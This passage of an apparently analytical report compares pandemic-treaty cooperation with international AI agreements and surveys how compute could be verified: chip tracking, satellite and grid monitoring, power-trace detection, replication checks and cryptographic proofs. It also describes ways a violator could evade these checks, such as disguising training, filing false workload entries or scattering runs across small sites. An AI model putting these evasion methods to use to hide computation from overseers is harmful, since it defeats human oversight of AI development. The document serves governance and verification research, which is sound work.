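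The independent panel proposed giving WHO powers like those of the nuclear inspectorate, including access to any country at short notice and standing visas for its experts. WHO's members did not adopt the idea at their assembly in May 2021. China was not the only obstacle, as Welsh found no Western government that had publicly offered to accept WHO inspections on demand.

### Distribution and enforcement problems

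Many proposals after the pandemic assumed that governments had failed to cooperate because they could cheat without punishment. Welsh thinks this confuses two kinds of problem. In an enforcement problem, everyone gains from an agreement but each party would gain more by breaking it while the others comply, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In a distribution problem, the parties disagree over how to divide an agreement's burdens and benefits.

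Suppose a rich country and a poor one can choose between two agreements. The first is worth 6 to the rich country and 2 to the poor one, and the second is worth 4 to the rich country and 5 to the poor one. Without an agreement, each gets 1. After signing either one, neither country would want to abandon it, but they might never sign because each holds out for the version it prefers. A payment from one to the other might help them agree, but inspections and penalties wouldn't. The treaties that protect the ozone layer worked partly because industrial countries set up a fund to cover poorer members' costs.

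Welsh considers distribution the main obstacle to cooperation on pandemics. Poor countries technically free ride on warnings that richer countries pay for, but a warning is of limited use to a country without laboratories or vaccines, and such a country's failure to contribute does little harm to others. Climate change is different, because a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted by one country cancels a tonne saved by another. The 2005 regulations required all countries to build up their ability to detect outbreaks, but offered poor countries no money to do it.

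Welsh also doubts that governments believed the slogan "no one is safe until everyone is safe". Some dangerous diseases in poor countries, such as Ebola, are unlikely to cause the same crisis in rich ones. Rich countries could also close their borders and buy vaccines, whatever happened elsewhere. Jit and colleagues give the case for the slogan, which is that controlling infections in one country reduces them in others and leaves the virus fewer chances to produce dangerous variants. Omicron's rapid spread supports that case. But Welsh's argument is about what governments believed, and the distribution of vaccines in 2021 suggests many rich ones did not think their safety depended on vaccinating everyone else first.

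The argument is less convincing for outbreak reporting. Welsh treats governments' uncertainty about whether others will report honestly as a real problem, but a smaller one than distribution. Yet a few weeks of silence at the start of an epidemic may do more damage than years of underfunding. It is hard to know how much difference earlier data from Wuhan would have made, because several rich countries responded badly even after being warned.

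### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's member states adopted the legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but it cannot take effect until the member states finish an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them.

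The idea responds to an old grievance. Jit and colleagues recount that Indonesia gave WHO genetic data on a bird flu virus, and WHO passed the data to a company that used it to make a vaccine, which it sold back to Indonesia. Indonesia then stopped sharing. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that African governments now insist that access to pathogens and a share of the benefits are inseparable. They propose that countries or regions keep pathogen samples and data, and that manufacturers sign contracts before using them. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports wide support among developing countries for making such contracts binding.

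Some negotiators reply that companies can often get a virus's genetic sequence anyway. Pakistan's delegate answered that this is not the same as lawful and traceable access, and that "countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back". The September 2026 round ended without consensus on which pathogens the annex should cover or which laboratories and databases should take part (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). In November one of the chairs described considerable progress on access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The negotiators now hope to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026), a year later than they first planned.

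The United States stayed out of the final negotiations on the agreement. In January 2025 President Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO, which took effect a year later. In July 2025 the administration also rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations. American reluctance predated Trump's second term. In May 2021 the Biden administration, along with Russia, had slowed a European push to start treaty negotiations immediately.

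In 2022, Welsh expected voluntary arrangements to do better than a new treaty. Governments have since adopted a binding text, which is more than that forecast implied, but they still disagree about what each should give and get in return. That disagreement supports Welsh's view that distribution is the harder problem.

### Doses, model weights and restraint

Sharing the benefits of AI most resembles sharing vaccines, but the giver may lose less. A government that donates a dose has one fewer, but it can copy model weights for almost nothing and keep the original. Letting foreigners use a model over the internet is more like donating a dose, because it takes up capacity on scarce chips.

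Sharing a vaccine is also safer for the supplier than sharing model weights. A rival could use copied weights for military purposes or to catch up in the AI race, and nobody could take them back. Even without that worry, rich countries were slow to share vaccines, and once supplies were plentiful they pressed COVAX to keep accepting their donations. Promises to share the most advanced models therefore deserve some scepticism. Access to older models is more plausible, and competition for influence might encourage it, as it did with vaccines.

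Joint research on AI safety is closer to inventing the vaccines. Countries can share a method for detecting a model's hidden faults without using it up, and each country gains if its rival's systems are less likely to escape control. But some safety research also makes models more useful, and companies may guard it as vaccine makers guarded their patents. Political disputes could also interfere. Jit and colleagues warned that the argument over the virus's origin had begun to threaten collaboration between American and Chinese scientists.

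Reporting a serious AI accident, like reporting an outbreak, would help other countries but could bring restrictions or blame on the government that reported it. Outsiders would also be less likely to discover the accident on their own, because an accident inside a data centre might leave no sign visible from outside. A new disease, by contrast, fills hospitals, and doctors and journalists start to talk about it, which is how WHO heard about the outbreak in Wuhan.

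The pandemic offers no close parallel to mutual restraint, in which each state gives up something it could build. Rich countries never promised to buy vaccines only through COVAX, and they announced many of their orders publicly, so better monitoring would not have changed how they bought them. A limit on training runs would pose an enforcement problem, as the missile treaties did, because either side might gain by secretly breaking it. Verification could help by showing whether each side was complying. There would also be a distribution problem, because a limit that preserved the American lead would suit the United States better than China, and inspections could not persuade China's leaders that those terms were fair.

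Fear of losing control of AI may not be enough to restrain rival countries, even though both would suffer. In the pandemic, governments faced a common danger but still put their own populations first when they thought they could protect them. They might be less confident that they could protect anyone from a superintelligence that had escaped a rival's control, since closing borders would not help. The slogan that no one is safe until everyone is safe would be truer of such a system than it was of the virus. But a government that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's could still decide that the safest course is to build the system first.

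## Finding chips and data centres abroad

A government that suspected its rival of secretly building a frontier system would first want to know what hardware the rival had. It could track chips from the factory or search for the data centres that house them. Scher and Thiergart recommend doing both but relying mainly on tracking chips. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of which contain no AI chips, whereas nearly all frontier chips come from a few factories. Keeping track of these chips is important because a missing one is hard to distinguish from other computer equipment at a distance.

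### From the factory to the owner

Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors at those plants could record every chip and follow it through testing, packaging and delivery. Koopmanschap and Barten would also prohibit sales to unmonitored buyers by default, and would halt production at any plant that inspectors could not track. Because inspectors record each chip, the method works for small clusters as well as large ones, although a small number of chips is easier to steal in transit.

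A secret factory would defeat this system, but Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build one for frontier chips today. Even if simpler chips became good enough, a factory making them would be easier to find than the data centres it supplied. Scher and Thiergart are less sure about the longer term, because very capable AI might discover new ways to make chips.

Chips already in use are harder to trace, because companies sold millions of them before anyone kept a central register. Sales records can account for some of them. Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a particular company, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A cluster of that size would still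 have far more chips than a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs.

Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't show which building they are in. Epoch AI estimated that in early 2025 its directory of clusters covered only about 2 per cent of the chips Nvidia had designed for sale in China.

### Checking a chip's location remotely

A verifier could also check a chip's location without visiting it. The chip exchanges signals with servers in known places, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip of five milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometres from the server. Measurements from several servers narrow the area. This could show that a chip sold to Brazil had not gone to China, without revealing which building it was in.

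The chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could send replies from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a major state. In 2024 they estimated that secure new chips were at least two years away, and that replacing most of the world's stock would then take more than a year. Engineers might add a secure processor and a tamper-proof case to existing chips sooner, but only to those the verifier had already found.

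### Smuggling and export controls

American export controls, which have restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, make verification easier if they leave fewer countries with enough chips to train a frontier model, because fewer governments then have to join an agreement. But the controls also give buyers a reason to hide their purchases. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

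*Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, which would be about a third of the country's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. Owners of smuggled chips would be reluctant to register them, so the Chinese government might not know where they all were either. An agreement might need to let owners declare such chips without punishment.

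The controls also push China towards making its own chips. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts that Beijing will keep supporting its high-tech industries despite a weaker economy. Chips that Huawei designs and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produces do not appear in the sales records of Nvidia or TSMC. Huawei's output is still small, but outsiders can only estimate it. If the controls kept foreign chips out, a growing share of China's compute would come from these domestic chips, and inspectors would need access to Chinese factories to count them.

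The American rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo.

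The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of full speed, they could perform just under 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. The rule adds together the compute of data centres that work as a linked system. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American buyers, and makes it harder for factories to treat chips from unapproved designers as exempt.

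Data centre operators will now have to find out who owns their customers and how much compute each customer uses. A verifier would want the same records to monitor rented chips in the reference case. But the rule serves American policy and gives China no information in return. It also gives Chinese companies another reason to use domestic chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as a way to win the competition over AI, and a government that sees them this way may be unwilling to relax them in exchange for inspections.

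### Power, cooling and satellite images

Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, so the servers for 100,000 chips are rated at 127.5 megawatts, about the average consumption of 106,000 American homes. The servers normally draw about 80 per cent of their rating, but cooling adds to the total. A site that uses this much electricity needs large power lines and has to get rid of an equal amount of heat.

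Satellite images show much of this equipment. Epoch AI looks for cooling units, backup generators and electrical substations, and uses older images to work out when the land was cleared and the roof was completed. It then combines the images with permits and information about chips to estimate a site's compute. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, for example, puts one site in Nebraska at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts. Thermal images can also show whether a site is operating. SatVu, a company that sells them, told DataCentreNews UK that its images have a resolution of 3.5 metres by day or night. None of these methods identifies the user, and Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as only a possible user of the Omaha site.

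Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. In a very small test they cite, an image classifier recognised every site above that size but missed the four smaller ones. The limit exists because a site of 10,000 chips needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a modest building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips need nothing distinctive. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a government deliberately hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

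More efficient chips also make power use a weaker sign of how much compute a site has. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to have more than four times as much compute by late 2028 but to use only two-thirds more power. Scher and Thiergart cite an annual increase in computing per watt by a factor of about 1.6. At that rate, compute that needs 100 megawatts today would need less than 10 in five years.

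Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that 16 H100s and their cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Utilities have found loads of this size before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that they had 4,000 sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

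A small cluster on its own meter would stand out because most businesses use less power at night, but it might not if it shared a meter with a much larger user. The more serious difficulty for an international agreement is that Parshall assumes the inspectors can trust the records. The American government could check its own companies this way, but a foreign verifier would have to depend on meters and utilities controlled by the state it was inspecting.

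### How small a hidden site can matter

Whether a verifier has to worry about small sites depends on the compute threshold. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their full speed for a year (3.16 × 10⁷ seconds) would perform

16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

Sixteen H100s would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling for training runs in a draft treaty that lets clusters of this size go unregistered. They would need 500 years to reach 10²⁶. A single site of 16 chips is therefore of little concern under either limit. The table shows how many H100s it would take to reach various totals in one year.

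| Training run (FLOP) | H100s needed | Rated power of servers | What satellites could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive |
| 10²⁵ | 800 | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10²⁶ | 8,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, near the limit of reliable detection |
| 10²⁷ | 80,000 | 100 MW | A conspicuous site |

Satellites alone would probably be enough to find a hidden site that could exceed a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, but they would be almost useless if the threshold were 10²⁴ FLOP.

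A violator could use fewer chips for longer, but a slow run may not be worth starting if a later one on better hardware would overtake it. Parshall uses a formula in which the longest worthwhile run, in years, is 1/(h + s + i), where h, s and i are the annual growth rates of hardware performance for a given price, of algorithmic efficiency and of spending. At today's rates the limit is about four and a half months, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 21,000 H100s. Under an agreement that greatly slowed all three, the limit would be about two years, and 4,000 H100s would be enough. Such an agreement would therefore make smaller hidden sites more useful to a violator.

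### Training across scattered sites

A violator might also divide a training run among several sites. In ordinary training, chips exchange data constantly, so developers put the chips in one building. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and then the sites combine their changes.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reviews recent progress in training models across multiple sites. A 2025 method lets chips continue training while the sites exchange updates, and a 2026 method from Google tolerates equipment failures and different types of chip. The chips that trained Covenant-72B, a model released in 2026, spent 94.5 per cent of their time computing, so communication caused little delay. According to a 2025 analysis, 23 large data centres linked by 4,800 kilometres of cable could work together on one training run. Developers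 have legitimate reasons to spread training across sites, because a single site may not be able to get enough electricity.

Scattering a run over very small sites wastes a lot of compute, because the copies of the model at different sites diverge and each site's limited memory restricts the model's size. In Rahman's simulation, a run that nominally reached 10²⁶ FLOP under the strictest proposed limit on unregistered clusters would produce a model no better than an efficient run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a single site. The hardware would cost billions of dollars, compared with a few million for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Parshall, who revised the simulator and assumed faster connections, finds a much smaller loss. Both extrapolate from smaller experiments. Scher and Thiergart add that a state determined to break an agreement would readily pay 30 per cent more to divide a run among 20 medium-sized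 sites.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. It takes seriously a critic's argument that AI compute is just ordinary distributed computing, and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. Rahman is less pessimistic and recommends tracking chips, auditing companies' finances, protecting whistleblowers and requiring owners to register high-memory clusters as well as fast ones. These measures would still work if no single building looked suspicious, but they are much more intrusive than watching a few dozen large sites from space.

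### The chance of finding a hidden site

Dividing a run among more sites gives inspectors more chances to find one of them. Parshall estimates that an American violator would need about 130 sites with 16 chips each to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in two years, and that about 235,000 commercial and industrial sites use enough power to mask such a cluster. A random visit to one of these sites would have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding a cluster. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one cluster, inspectors would need to make about 2,700 visits a year for two years. American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 a year.

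For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the violator would need ten times as many sites, and fewer than 300 inspection visits a year would be enough. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors would need to make about 24,000 visits a year. These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a hidden cluster when they visit. If they missed half of the clusters they visited, they would need about twice as many visits. The estimates also depend on good records of American businesses and their electricity use, so they do not show how well foreign inspectors would do in China.

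Scattered sites also involve more people. Parshall expects each 16-chip site to need about one repair visit a year, and electricians and building staff might notice the equipment too. If 100 people know about a project and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it each year, the chance that at least one reports it within two years is 87 per cent. Baker and colleagues put more weight on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies than on satellite images, but caution that the results depend on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. A government could choose people it trusted and threaten their families, so the 1 per cent figure may be far too high.

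The AI Futures Project makes the most optimistic estimate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), it thinks the United States and China could use customer records and the visibility of the largest sites to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion that gave its owner a decisive advantage. In their summary of the case for the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that their owners could declare.

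Even if these estimates are right, the count would not be complete enough for the reference case. If 1.5 per cent of today's 17.1 million H100-equivalents stayed hidden and worked as one cluster, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under 12 days. *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for detection, and a cluster of that size could do the same in two days. Plan A can tolerate this because its declared projects would have far more compute and would stay ahead. An agreement that forbids every undeclared run above 10²⁶ FLOP can't, so it would need either a much more complete count or a higher threshold.

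### Counting chips on site

At declared data centres, inspectors could check the owner's list of chips by sampling, as they checked lists of missiles under the START treaties. If 2,000 of 100,000 declared chips were missing, a sample of 150 from the list would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. For the same chance of detecting a shortfall of 80 chips, enough for 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, inspectors would need a sample of about 3,700.

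Scher and Thiergart suggest using cameras to watch the chips between visits, guarding the perimeters, and moving the chips into fewer buildings, where their owners could still use them remotely. Fewer buildings would make the chips cheaper to count and a missing one easier to notice. The main obstacle is political, because both governments would have to admit foreign inspectors to many commercial sites and perhaps some military ones. Even a complete count would not show what the chips were computing.

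## Checking encrypted work in a known data centre

The owner of a data centre normally encrypts much of the evidence of what its chips are computing, so that only someone with the right key can read it. AI companies use encryption to keep out thieves and foreign spies, and in the reference case the verifier works for a foreign government.

### What encryption hides

Encryption can protect data in storage, in transit or in use. In storage, it makes a stolen disk of model weights useless to anyone without the key. In transit, it protects data on a cable, such as a customer's question on its way to a model, but this protection often ends at a gateway inside the data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, note that traffic between machines in the same building commonly travels unencrypted. Data in use is the hardest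 to protect, because a chip ordinarily has to decrypt numbers before it can multiply them, and whoever runs the machine could then read them. Confidential computing uses chip features to keep data and code encrypted or isolated from the machine's operator while in use.

An outsider without the encryption keys can still measure how much electricity the chips draw, and how much data crosses a cable and when. These measurements show that the chips are busy, but high electricity use could mean either training or inference, because both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers.

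Even a monitor that could tell training from inference often could not judge compliance. A permitted run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a forbidden one twice that size may look identical on any given day, because they differ only in total compute. Baker and colleagues add that developers increasingly use finished models to write training data for new ones, so inference can itself be part of a forbidden project.

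Handing over the keys would give the rival government the model, so engineers are looking for other ways to check.

### Chips that certify their own work

One approach builds the monitoring into the AI chip. A feature called secure boot restricts the chip to approved system software. That software can record the chip's work, and a secret key inside the chip lets the chip sign statements that nobody can forge. These signed statements, called attestations, could certify that a given program turned specific data into a specific set of weights, without disclosing the program, the data or the weights.

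With confidential computing, the verifier could also test the model. The owner encrypts the weights, the verifier encrypts the test questions, and each releases them only to a program that both have read in advance. The chip runs the program and signs the result, which may be a simple pass or fail. Neither side sees what the other supplied. Harack explains that the questions need protecting because a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass them.

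The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated the procedure. All three inspected the code before it was run on private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use the procedure widely today for commercial models.

An owner might withhold the attestation for a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip could keep a protected count of the attestations it has issued, so that a missing one would leave a gap. Another proposal is a chip that stops working properly unless it regularly receives a licence. This would also disable hidden clusters, but a verifier that issued the licences could cripple a rival's AI industry. In a milder version, the verifier would learn of every licence but could not refuse one.

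All of these schemes fail if the owner can tamper with the chip, which sits in the owner's building and may come from a manufacturer in the owner's country. Such features have a mixed security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. Harack warns that it might be foolhardy to rely on today's versions of these features against a determined effort by the United States or China.

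Software updates can fix some flaws, but a flaw in the circuits usually means replacing the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The world's stock is now equivalent to more than 16 million H100s.

### Taps on the cables

A network tap is a separate device that copies data as it passes between chips or servers. The verifier would compare a random sample of this traffic with the declared work. Because the traffic can include model weights and training data, the analysis would have to run on secure machines that output only whether the traffic matches the declared work.

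Taps can work with chips that nobody trusts, but the most informative ones are difficult to build. Connections between individual chips carry terabytes of data a second through proprietary parts, which manufacturers would have to redesign. Connections between servers are slower and easier to reach, but tapping them reveals less. Even at 100 gigabytes a second, a tap that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds. If the owner encrypts the traffic, the secure machines also need the keys. The final step is to prove from the recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program, which Baker and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

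Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the traffic instead of interpreting it. Inspectors would divide a site's chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Text needs little bandwidth, so the groups could still serve customers, but they could not efficiently exchange the large updates that training requires.

If each chip produces 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second and each token takes four bytes, a group needs an outside connection of about one megabyte a second. Sending one full update of a model with a trillion weights over that connection, at two bytes per weight, would take about 23 days. The verifier would only have to make sure that nobody added a faster cable, and could do this without seeing any code or data. The limit is less secure against newer training methods that let scattered sites work together, because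 those methods exchange updates less often and can compress them.

### What the power supply reveals

Sensors attached to the power supply do not depend on the chip's own security features, and they reveal little about the model. Baker and colleagues discuss several ways to use them. The verifier could convert energy into an estimate of operations, but the energy needed for each operation varies with the type of work, the chip's clock speed and the cooling. It could also use the sensors to measure how long the chips were running and then calculate how much of that time the declared work explains:

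chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves, and it can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent. Suppose the verifier assumes 40 per cent at a site with 100,000 H100s, while the owner's engineers have secretly reached 50 per cent. The declared work could appear to fill the whole year but take only four-fifths of it. In the remaining time the chips could perform more than 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the threshold used in earlier examples. If the verifier assumes 50 per cent to be safe, an honest owner who achieves only 40 per cent will be unable to account for a fifth of its chip time.

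A more precise method compares the detailed pattern of current a chip draws with the pattern its declared work should produce. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one Nvidia H200. A probe clamped to the chip's power supply recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained a small model, ran inference or sat idle. Kimpson fitted the detection software only to recordings of inference and idling, so that it would flag anything else as suspicious.

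The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Two other teams had tried a different method in 2026, using software fitted to labelled examples of training. Kimpson reports that they identified training with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy under ordinary conditions. When training was disguised in some ways the software had not learned from, detection fell to 43 per cent in one study and to between 48 and 88 per cent in the other, although an additional test raised the second study's rate to at least 98 per cent.

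Kimpson's method depends on the original recordings. When the recordings left out idling, the alarm was on for almost all of the time the chip was idle, so an inspector would soon have noticed the mistake. But when the recordings were contaminated with a small amount of training, the software could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work. Inspectors can test the system with work they know to be training, but this does not expose every kind of contamination, so they would need close control of the chips while making the recordings.

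The experiment was also far smaller than a real site. At the same false-alarm rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. A verifier might cope by investigating only when many chips triggered alarms together, as they probably would during a large training run, but Kimpson did not test this. Kimpson also did not test an owner who keeps adjusting a disguise until it works. All the permitted work was inference or idling, so the experiment does not show whether current readings could distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

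In 2024, Scher and Thiergart doubted that power readings alone would be enough against a well-resourced state, but thought temporary access to the owner's code would help. Kimpson's results suggest that supervised access to the owner's chips could help in the same way.

### Repeating part of the work

A verifier can check a declaration in much more detail by repeating some of the computation. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. The owner would supply two consecutive copies and the data and code used between them. The verifier's machines would rerun the training from the earlier copy to check whether it produces the later one. For inference, they would rerun a sample of past queries. For a physics simulation declared as non-AI work, they would recompute the steps between two saved states.

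These machines would have access to the owner's most valuable secrets, so they would have to be in a trusted cluster, a small data centre that both sides guard. The verifier would provide the chips and protect them from tampering. The owner would control everything that left the building, search the staff and perhaps line the rooms with metal to block radio signals. The only output might be a yes or no for each job.

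The trusted cluster could also test whether a genuine run complied with the rules. Both sides could inspect a fixed set of tests in advance, but these may miss something unexpected. Human auditors could follow up a surprising result, but they would remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues suggest using AI auditors, which could design new tests as they went and have their memories erased afterwards. Both governments would have to trust the auditing model as well as the computers running it.

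Repeating a computation exactly is hard because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips divide long sums among many parts of the chip, which may finish in a different order each time, so two runs can give slightly different results even when nobody is cheating.

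Engineers can help make inference repeatable by fixing the order of the sums, the grouping of customers' questions and the random numbers that the model uses to choose its words. Cankaya and colleagues report that in 2026 DeepSeek released software that makes inference in a large commercial model exactly repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed. Differences between runs are harder to eliminate in training, although in some experiments they have been small compared with the signs of cheating.

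A record that the verifier can reproduce may still be false, because the owner might have constructed it without doing the training it describes. To make this harder, the two sides could choose the model's starting weights and the order of the training data at random. The verifier could also check that each saved copy of the model has partly memorised the data it was just trained on, as normally happens. These measures counter the known methods of fabrication, but researchers have done only limited testing and cannot rule out new methods. The two sides also cannot fix the order of the data in advance if the model generates the data during training, as in some kinds of reinforcement learning.

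### How large a sample the verifier needs

Suppose the owner of 100,000 H100s declares a year's work as 100,000 entries, each equal to one chip working for a year, or about 1.26 × 10²² FLOP. The owner has also secretly performed a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. That run used about 7,900 chip-years, and the owner has covered the gap with 7,900 false entries. After receiving the complete list, the verifier chooses n entries at random. The chance that at least one of them is false is about

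1 − (1 − 0.079)ⁿ.

The verifier has to re-run 37 entries for a 95 per cent chance of detection, and 56 for a 99 per cent chance. A trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips could re-run 37 entries in about two weeks. Smaller runs require much larger samples.

| Undeclared run (FLOP) | False entries | Sample for a 95% chance of detection | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 7,900 | 37 | 2 weeks |
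| 10²⁵ | 790 | 380 | 4.5 months |
| 10²⁴ | 79 | 3,700 | 3.7 years |

The verifier could reduce the work by re-running only a tenth of each chosen entry, as long as false entries are false throughout.

It also has to add up the entries. If the owner had left out the 7,900 chip-years, every entry on the list would be true, but the total would be only 92,100. The owner would then have to explain why the power sensors had shown the other chips working.

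Neither check would catch an owner whose chips do more work than the verifier expects. In the earlier example, where utilisation was 50 per cent instead of 40, the declared jobs would all be genuine and would appear to fill the year. A larger sample would not help, because the list would contain no false entries. The verifier would need a better estimate of how efficiently the chips could work, or sensors that could detect the extra job.

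### Proofs that need no trusted cluster

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the trusted cluster for some checks. The owner first gives the verifier a code that matches only one set of weights but does not reveal them. For each output the model produces, the owner's computers also produce a proof that it came from those weights and the given input. The verifier can check the proof on its own machines without trusting the owner's chips or seeing the weights.

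The main difficulty is the amount of computing such a proof requires. Baker and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that a proof took about 500,000 times as much computing as the work it verified, based on inference with Llama-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights. One proof system needed 803 seconds for each token on an Nvidia A100. In a separate test, the same model on the same type of chip ordinarily produced 668 tokens a second, so the proof took about 536,000 times as long (803 × 668). This is a rough comparison for one proof system, and it does not cover training or later improvements in the technique.

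At that rate, 100,000 chips devoted to proofs could verify the output of one-fifth of a chip. A thousandfold improvement would raise this to 200 chips, which might be enough for spot checks but not for a whole site. The systems that Baker and colleagues reviewed also revealed the model's architecture (how its parts are arranged), which developers often keep secret. Even with proof that one computation took place, the verifier would still have to establish what else the chips did.

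### Proving a claim without showing the model

Encryption causes much of the verifier's difficulty, but the most promising solutions also rely on it. Harack argues that computers could be better inspectors than people because programmers can write code that keeps and transmits nothing beyond the agreed result. Both governments can read that code in full before it runs, whereas neither can be sure what a human inspector will remember. If this approach worked, the verifier would learn whether its rival was complying and almost nothing else. In Coe and Vaynman's model, two rivals can always reach a deal under that condition.

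In Harack's plan for the most sensitive work, the owner's computers produce a hash of their data as they run. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the code, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from it. The verifier keeps the hashes. Later, the owner takes the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee, where the verifier's programs confirm that the data match the hashes and then test for compliance. The owner cannot substitute different data to hide a violation, and the verifier receives only the hashes and the test results.

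This leaves the problem of who makes the device that calculates the hashes. China and the United States might each suspect a secret function in a device made by the other. Cankaya and colleagues propose a design in which each side has to trust only its own processors. The device would sit where data enter and leave the site, and all traffic would pass through it.

The design relies on passive optical splitters, pieces of glass that divide the light in a fibre and contain no electronics. A processor calculates hashes of the traffic and sends them to the verifier along a separate fibre. A splitter gives the owner a copy of everything on that fibre, so the owner can check that only the correct hashes are leaving. The owner stores the original traffic, and the verifier can later choose any hash and require the owner to reproduce the work behind it in a secure facility. With 3,200 random challenges,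 the verifier would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting false records if one in a thousand were false.

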